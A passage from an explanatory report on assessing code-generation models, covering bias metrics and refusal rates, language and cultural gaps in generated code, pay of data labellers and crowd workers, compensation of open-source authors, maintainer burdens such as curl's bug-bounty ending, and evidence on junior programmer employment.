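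If the function selects 60 of 500 women and 100 of 500 men, the ratio is 12%/20%, or 0.6. The four-fifths rule, an American guideline for employers, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible indirect discrimination. A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in qualifications that matter for the job, but it does mean that somebody needs to justify the function's selection rule.

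A refusal can also pass as fairness. Du and colleagues define the refusal rate, R, as the share of responses that don't use the sensitive attribute. This includes good functions that leave it out as well as replies that contain no usable code. They combine it with E, which is 1 when the remaining responses favour all groups equally often and 0 when they always favour the same group:

FairScore = R + E − R × E

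A model that declines 90% of requests and favours men in the rest scores 0.9. A model that never refuses, but favours men in half its programs and women in the other half, scores a perfect 1 even though every program discriminates. The score describes the model's overall leanings, which is useful for research, but it doesn't show how likely an applicant is to be judged by a program that discriminates.

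Counting unusable replies separately avoids this problem. Suppose 100 requests produce 50 programs that work and are unbiased, 30 that work but are biased, and 20 unusable replies. The maker could include the unusable replies and report that 70% of responses were unbiased, even though only 50% of requests produced a working, unbiased program.

### Whom the models and the tests serve less well

A model can also be unfair by working better for some programmers than for others. Bui and colleagues list differences between human languages and between programming languages among the known forms of bias in code generation. A high score on Python tasks written in English doesn't measure how well the model will handle requests in Swahili from a school in Tanzania, or whether it can maintain a government office's old COBOL program.

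An assessor can measure the effect of the prompt's language by translating the requests and keeping the tests unchanged. Suppose a model solves 160 of 200 tasks in English (80%) and 138 in Swahili (69%). It solves 130 in both languages, 30 only in English and eight only in Swahili. If language made no difference, the 38 tasks with different results should split roughly evenly. A split at least as uneven as 30 to eight would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. A programmer fluent in Swahili should check the translations before the test, since clumsy wording would make the model look worse than it is.

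Comparing programming languages is harder because a fair task in one may be unnatural in another. Tasks written by people who use the language make better tests than translated Python exercises, and the Ruby on Rails tests are an example of a programming community writing its own. An assessor should also compare prices, because providers usually charge by the token and the same request can take more tokens in some human languages than in English. Programmers who write their requests in those languages may therefore pay more and get a worse answer.

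These gaps disadvantage people such as students still learning English and programmers who use less common programming languages. They can often get better results by writing in English or switching to Python, but then they have to make up for a shortcoming in the product.

Representative training data should cover languages proportionally, so an assessor with access to the data can count files by programming language and by the human language of their comments. But it isn't obvious what those shares should be proportional to. A language used by 1% of programmers could make up 1% of the data and still have too few examples for the model to learn it well. Xu and colleagues cite research on voice datasets that recommends collecting extra material from underrepresented groups, which may be the better approach for code too. Assessors can test whether the extra material helped by measuring the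 model's performance in each language.

To assess diversity, the remaining aspect of equity, an assessor can ask who chose the data and the tests, and whether their views changed any decisions. Counting the nationalities in a team is easier, but doesn't show whether its members influenced decisions.

The bias tests also have gaps. Du and colleagues took their occupations and college subjects from American statistics, and their racial groups are White, Black, Asian and Hispanic. Rabbi and colleagues cover five religious positions, including atheism but not Judaism, and acknowledge leaving out disability and nationality. Neither set of tests covers caste, so a firm that sells hiring software in India could choose a model with an excellent score without knowing whether its code discriminates by caste, one of the most important local risks.

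### Culture and religion

Culture and religion belong to social acceptability, the dimension that the fewest surveyed practitioners (40.6%) rated relevant. Model developers also publish little about it. In their later audit, Xu and colleagues found that culture and religion each averaged at most 1.62 out of 5 for disclosure, even when they included all linked documents. At least 15 of the 26 models had no evidence on either aspect.

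The dimension sounds vague, but some of it is easy to test. Take a generated function that checks names on a registration form:

```
def valid_name(name):
    return name.isascii() and " " in name
```

It accepts "Mary Smith" but rejects "José García", because of the accents, and "Sukarno", because many Indonesians have only one name. An assessor could ask for 100 registration forms and count how many accept each name on a varied list. Similar tests are possible for other kinds of evidence:

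| Evidence | What to test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Forms, searches and sorting | The program demands a surname |
| Calendars | Working days and holidays | It schedules a Cairo office's deliveries for Friday |
| Scripts | Entering, storing and displaying text | It shows Arabic from left to right |
| Offensive terms | Variable names, comments and sample data | An invented criminal always has a name from the same ethnic group |

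A list of offensive words can help with the last row, but someone has to read the matches because some uses are acceptable. GitHub changed the default name for a project's main branch from "master" to "main" in 2020 because "master" is associated with slavery, but the word is harmless in "master's degree". A program that filters abuse may also need a list of slurs to work.

On religion, researchers have mainly tested for discrimination. In Rabbi and colleagues' tests, between 5.5% and 16.4% of the four models' programs changed their decision when a person's religion changed. Such tests don't measure whether a program works for religious people. A timetabling program that ignores students' beliefs would pass even if it put every exam on a Saturday, when observant Jews could not attend.

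There is a reasonable case for dropping the dimension. The taxonomy already covers a form that rejects real names, which is incorrect, and a program that penalises Muslims, which is unfair. The dimension's other requirements can be impossible to satisfy. Xu and colleagues say that developers should align a model's inputs, outputs and development with commonly held religious principles, but religions disagree. Many Muslims regard charging interest as forbidden, while an ordinary bank needs software that calculates it. A model that refused to write such software would impose one group's beliefs on everybody else.

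The best argument for keeping the dimension is that people forget these problems when the list doesn't mention them. Most of the surveyed practitioners had overlooked social acceptability, and a general correctness test may contain only names like Mary Smith. The low relevance rating isn't conclusive, because most people can easily overlook a problem that affects only a minority.

The dimension would be more useful with a narrower requirement. A model should be able to follow a user's cultural or religious needs when the user explains them, and its programs shouldn't exclude people by default. An assessor could ask for a repayment plan without interest, or a timetable that avoids particular holy days, and check whether the program meets the request. The assessor wouldn't have to decide which religious principles are correct. Testing the code can't resolve objections to how the makers built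 the model, such as a believer's refusal to use a product trained on material they consider sacred. The assessor would have to ask the communities concerned about those objections and record any disagreement.

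## Assessing effects on data workers, open-source maintainers and programmers

Code-generation models also affect the people who labelled the data, wrote the original code or used to make a living writing the kind of programs the models generate. The ES-CodeGen taxonomy covers labellers and code authors under labour rights and social responsibility, but it does not cover lost programming jobs, so an assessor has to add them.

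### Labellers in Kenya

The best-documented case of labellers' pay is that of the Kenyan workers who helped make ChatGPT less toxic. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on payslips, internal documents and interviews with four workers. From November 2021, around three dozen people labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence so that OpenAI could build a filter. They worked for Sama, an outsourcing firm that markets itself as an "ethical AI" company, and took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour.

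OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama replied that this rate also covered infrastructure, benefits and team leaders, and that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, though it wouldn't say which jobs paid the most. The gap between OpenAI's rate and workers' pay is therefore a poor measure of Sama's profit. But doubling the lowest take-home pay would have added only about 11% to OpenAI's bill, before taxes.

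The two sides also disagree about the workload. Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. At 200 passages, a worker would have under three minutes for each, and some passages were over 1,000 words long. All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally and the pressure to produce more left little time for counselling. Sama said therapists were available at any time. An assessor could resolve much of this disagreement by asking how many passages each person labelled per shift and how many counselling sessions they attended.

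Ending such work can hurt the workers too. When Sama cancelled the contracts early, most of the labellers moved to projects without their monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. A firm that discovers bad conditions at a supplier may do more good by paying for shorter shifts than by ending the contract.

### Comparing a wage with what people need

Kenya sets minimum wages by occupation and place, so Perrigo compared the labellers with receptionists in Nairobi, whose minimum was $1.52 an hour. The comparison may make the labellers look slightly worse off than they were, because their pay is reported after tax and a legal minimum is normally stated before tax.

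The choice of occupation can determine the result. Suppose a labeller in a large Kenyan city earns 30,000 shillings a month before tax in 2026. The minimum wages below come from The Star's *Cotu backs new wage rise as businesses brace for higher labour costs* (2026), and the living wage comes from the Global Living Wage Coalition's *Living Wage for Lake Naivasha, Kenya* (2025).

| Benchmark | Shillings a month | Labeller's pay as a share of it |
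|---|---|---|
| Minimum for a general labourer | 18,047 | 166% |
| Minimum for a night watchman | 20,134 | 149% |
| Minimum for a cashier | 40,724 | 74% |
| Living wage in smaller towns (2025) | 40,655 | 74% |

An employer could truthfully say that it pays well above the minimum wage, and a critic that it pays a quarter less. WageIndicator's *Minimum Wage Increased in Kenya from 01 May 2026* (2026) reports that the labourer's minimum rose by 12% on that date, so the comparison also needs a date. The order in Grant Thornton's *Wages guide 2026* (2026) specifies that the legal rates exclude housing allowance, so an assessor has to subtract any such allowance from the salary before comparing them.

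A living wage is an estimate of what a worker needs to earn for a family to live decently:

living wage = family's basic costs / workers per family + taxes and payroll deductions

For Lake Naivasha, the Coalition estimates that a family of five has costs of 56,762 shillings a month and assumes 1.69 workers per family. Each worker therefore has to take home about 33,600 shillings a month, which means earning 40,655 before taxes and deductions. A labeller who lives alone could manage on less, while one who supports the whole family would need far more.

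Sama's junior labellers had a basic salary of 21,000 shillings a month, plus bonuses worth about 8,600 for reading explicit material. Global Living Wage Coalition's *Update report Kenya Rural Kericho 2023 JUNE* (2023) gives the living-wage estimate closest in time, 26,932 shillings for a rural area in June 2022. The Standard's *How workers are coping with widening wage costs gap* gives a 2023 figure of 35,518 for smaller towns. If the labellers' figures are before tax, they earned about 110% of the rural living wage and 83% of the small-town one. Without the bonuses, the shares fall to 78% and 59%. Nairobi is probably more expensive than either place, so the pay was probably below a living wage there.

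### Crowd workers and unpaid time

The crowd workers who marked personal data for BigCode worked on actual code, unlike the Kenyan labellers. BigCode paid 1,399 of them, in 35 countries, a total of $39,000. Hughes and colleagues explain that BigCode set the rate at $7.30 an hour to match or exceed the US federal minimum wage. BigCode also accepted workers only from countries where $7.30 had at least the purchasing power of $16.50 in the United States, the highest state minimum wage at the time. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) gives the federal minimum as $7.25 and reports paying its own annotators a median of about $11.41.

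Workers spent an average of 3.1 hours each on the job, or about 4,300 hours in total. Dividing the published total of $39,000 by those hours gives roughly $9 an hour, which is above the promised rate. It is also well above an older estimate, cited in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk earned a median of $1.77 an hour. Even at the higher rate, though, three hours' work is too little to live on.

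Hours worked are usually the least reliable figure in a calculation of hourly pay. The same paper on Mechanical Turk cites research in which workers overestimated their time by 38%. If a worker earns $9 in an hour recorded by a timer but reports 83 minutes, the calculated wage falls to $6.50 an hour. But the timer can miss time spent reading instructions or looking for the next task.

BigCode had considered firms that employ salaried labellers, but most wouldn't give enough information or guarantees about pay. Even a well-meaning model maker may therefore be unable to verify its suppliers' wages. BigCode also relied on unpaid work. Hughes and colleagues estimate that staff of the two host companies contributed the equivalent of six full-time jobs and that volunteers contributed at least as much. The volunteers were mostly researchers who chose to take part, so this is hardly exploitation,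 but an audit limited to paid workers would omit their work.

Unpaid waiting matters more to people who depend on the work. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, who earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for this time. At those figures, someone who also waits eight unpaid hours earns $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. A union helped run the survey, so unhappy workers may have been more likely to answer.

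Freelancers also have to cover costs that an employer would normally share. WageIndicator's *Living Wages in the Gig Economy* (2024) therefore calculates a separate "living tariff" for them, which includes their full social security contributions and the costs of doing the job. An assessor can make a similar adjustment:

effective hourly pay = (payments − work costs − employer's share of social security) / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

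### Programmers who write and grade training tasks

Model makers now also hire programmers to write tasks and judge how well models complete them. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) listed 350 open coding roles, typically at $35 to $140 an hour, with a median of $60. Median rates for software and IT work in AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* range from $30 at Rise Data Labs to $110 at IXO, though the platforms may recruit in different countries and for different skills. These are advertised rates from a site that earns commission on some sign-ups, and they don't show what anyone earned or how many hours they worked.

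A high rate also means little if the work stops without notice. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, follows Katya, an unemployed content marketer who took a job through Mercor, a company that sells training data. She had to install monitoring software, and nobody told her whose model she was training. The project paused two days after she started, and a manager later announced it was over. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. Katya isn't a programmer, but a programmer's contract could end just as suddenly.

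Several lawsuits concern whether data workers are independent contractors. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports that a case filed on 8 May 2026 accuses Mercor of misclassifying more than 30,000 workers as contractors to avoid payroll taxes and benefits. Scale AI, another supplier of training data, agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle similar claims while denying liability, and the settlement doesn't establish that the claims were true. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* explains that California law makes it hard to treat people as contractors while controlling their work. King & Siegel is an employment law firm that seeks such workers as clients.

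*AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling* (Bindley, 2026) reports that other workers have sued Mercor over their personal data. One complaint alleges that the company monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients, according to the blog Law in Action. The blog also describes a report that Mercor had tried to buy people's past work, which some said they didn't own. If a programmer sells code that belongs to a former employer, the programmer is paid, but the model's maker still has no right to the code.

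An assessor can ask the supplier for the median and lowest effective pay, the hours offered each week, the notice given before a project ends and the data that any monitoring software collects. Contracts and age checks are the best available evidence on whether workers are legally employed. Published documents are unlikely to include them, since none of the 26 models in Xu and colleagues' audit got the top disclosure score for legal employment.

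### Paying the authors of training code

In the taxonomy, "fair wages" also covers people who wrote the code that model makers used for training. One respondent in Xu and colleagues' survey wrote of programmers "not getting the recognition or compensation they deserve".

The usual reply is that open-source licences allow anyone to use the code for free, including commercially. This argument is strong for permissively licensed code, because its authors chose not to ask for payment. But most of them did ask for credit, which models' output rarely includes. The argument is weaker for copyleft code, whose authors set further conditions, and it doesn't apply to code without a licence.

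Even a model maker that wanted to pay for code would struggle to decide how much. If it divided $100 million equally among the 137 million repositories that BigCode downloaded, each would get 73 cents, probably less than the cost of finding and paying the owner. An equal split would also pay as much for a copied homework exercise as for a library that thousands of companies use.

Paying by contribution sounds fairer, but it requires a measure of what each author added. Retraining the model without one author's code is an obvious test, but it can miss contributions that overlap. Suppose Ana and Ben both publish the same useful library, and the model solves 50 of 100 tasks without it and 60 with either copy or both. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so by this test neither author contributed to the gain of ten tasks.

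The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this problem:

author's value = average gain from adding the author's code, over every order in which the authors could be added

If Ana's code is added first, the model solves ten more tasks, and if it is added second, the model solves no more, so her value is the average, five. Ben's is also five. Calculating this exactly requires the model's score for every combination of authors, and with only 20 authors that means training 2²⁰, or more than a million, models. Estimates take less computation, but they still depend on which tasks are in the test. Somebody who maintains a COBOL library would earn almost nothing if every task were in Python. If Ben had copied Ana's library, he would still receive half of the payment she deserved.

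A model's developer could pay programmers whenever the model's output resembles their code. This would compensate those whose code the model copies closely, but not those whose code contributed to its more general abilities. Tools that trace generated code to its source often find no match, so many uses would go unpaid.

A simpler option is to give a share of revenue to maintainers of widely used projects, or to organisations that support them, without measuring what each person's code contributed. An assessor can check how much was paid and to how many recipients. Most authors would receive nothing, but the money would help keep the shared code maintained.

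Platforms can also keep the money paid for their contributors' work. In 2024, Stack Overflow agreed to supply its content to OpenAI. The people who had written the answers received no share, and the site suspended some users who tried to delete or deface their posts in protest.

### Question sites and open-source projects

The obvious measure of activity on a question site is the number of new posts. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics sites, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites.

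This comparison is much better than a graph of Stack Overflow alone, because the site was already losing activity, but it can't rule out causes that affected only Stack Overflow, such as stricter moderation. Votes on new posts changed little, so people weren't taking only their worst questions elsewhere.

Fewer public questions aren't necessarily a loss, because a beginner who gets a correct answer from a model saves time for both themselves and the volunteers who would have answered. The harm comes when nobody publishes the answer to a new problem, because other programmers can't find it and future models can't learn from it. A more useful measure than the number of questions would be the share of questions about recently released software that receive a good public answer within a week.

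For maintainers, the main cost is the time they spend on bad reports and proposed changes:

time per real fault = review time per report / share of reports that describe a real fault

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that more than 15% of the project's security reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. If three people each spend half an hour on every report, the time needed to find one real vulnerability rises from about ten person-hours to 30. The project stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026, largely because of poor machine-written ones.

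The share of valid reports can fall for other reasons. Cash rewards attract careless reporters, whether or not they use a model, and real faults become rarer as a project fixes them. Maintainers also can't always tell who or what wrote a report. To separate these causes, an assessor could compare projects that pay rewards with similar ones that don't, before and after models became common.

The same kind of tool can also help. In 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers used AI-based analysers to find possible faults in curl and sent Stenberg a long list, which led to around 50 fixes. The main difference was that a competent person had checked the results first. An assessor should therefore count accepted fixes as well as rejected reports, and the hours spent on each.

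Some projects have restricted who can contribute or how. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-assisted contributions in 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. In January 2026 tldraw, which makes drawing software, began closing all pull requests from outsiders. Counting such policies gives a rough idea of maintainers' frustration, but Gentoo's reasons show that a ban isn't always a response to overwork. Closing a project to outsiders also excludes careful newcomers, who may have hoped to learn by contributing.

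Open-source maintainers can lose income when fewer people visit their websites. Tailwind CSS is a free toolkit for styling websites, and its maker earns money by selling ready-made designs, which many people discover through the online documentation. Adam Wathan, the company's founder, said in January 2026 that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by almost 80%, even though more people than ever used the toolkit. The company had just laid off three of its four engineers.

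AI probably explains much of this, since an agent can write Tailwind code without its user ever opening the documentation. But competitors also give away similar designs, and many customers had paid once for permanent access. Agents can also produce designs like the ones the company sells, so sales might not recover even if the visitors returned. After the news spread, companies including Google began to sponsor the project. A small library whose maintainer attracts no publicity may get no such help.

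Maintainers receive some benefits directly, such as the free Copilot access GitHub has offered to maintainers of popular open-source projects. An assessor can record how many people use such an offer and what a subscription would have cost them. The subscription price may overstate the benefit to a maintainer who mostly needs fewer bad reports to read.

### Junior programmers

How many programmers a tool replaces depends on demand as well as productivity:

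programmers needed = software that customers will pay for / output per programmer

*Walking the Tightrope of LLMs for Software Development* (Ferino, Hoda and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in an experiment with almost 5,000 developers, those using Copilot completed about 26% more tasks a week. If that meant 26% more finished software, companies could produce the same amount with 21% fewer programmers. But cheaper software might lead customers to order more, and if they ordered 26% more, no jobs would disappear. The effect may also differ by experience, because juniors often do the small, well-defined tasks that models handle best.

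The strongest evidence of harm comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers kept growing. Across all occupations, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. The 13% figure controls for changes that affected a whole company, so a general hiring freeze can't easily explain it.

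Other researchers have found little or no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 occupations, including software development, to official records and found no significant change in earnings or hours (*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, 2025). The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States wasn't changing much faster than it had during earlier periods of technological change.

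These findings don't directly contradict each other. An average over all workers can hide a fall among the youngest, and people who already have jobs may keep them while companies hire fewer beginners. The data end in 2025 or earlier, before coding agents were used as widely as JetBrains found in mid-2026.

The timing makes it hard to tell whether AI caused any fall in the hiring of beginners. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, just as technology companies were reversing the rapid hiring of the pandemic and interest rates were rising. A tax change that year also made American companies spread their deductions for software development over several years. All three could reduce hiring. Companies that need to save money may find it easiest to stop recruiting beginners, so comparing younger and older staff within a company doesn't fully separate the effect of AI from these other causes.

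Counts of job advertisements and of redundancies attributed to AI can also mislead, because companies may advertise less without hiring less, and may blame AI for redundancies they would have made anyway. A better study would compare similar companies that adopted the tools at different times for reasons unrelated to their finances, and follow junior hiring in each. Even then, an assessor couldn't attribute a particular number of lost jobs to one model, since most companies could have bought a competitor's instead.

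Ferino and colleagues interviewed 22 software practitioners between October 2024 and September 2025. Thirteen expected AI to cause many job losses, seven were neutral and two disagreed. The opinions of such a small group, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, can't establish what will happen to employment. The interviews are more useful for understanding how the work is changing. Some participants described models as a safe place to ask questions, but the researchers found that developers risked losing skills and had fewer opportunities for mentoring.

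Losing mentoring could harm junior programmers even if employment stays the same. A junior who asks a model instead of a colleague may finish sooner but miss an explanation that would have helped with the next task. A firm can count how often senior programmers review juniors' work, though that number also changes with deadlines and remote working. It can also ask juniors to fix an unfamiliar bug without a model when they join and another a year later, then compare their progress with that of earlier recruits.
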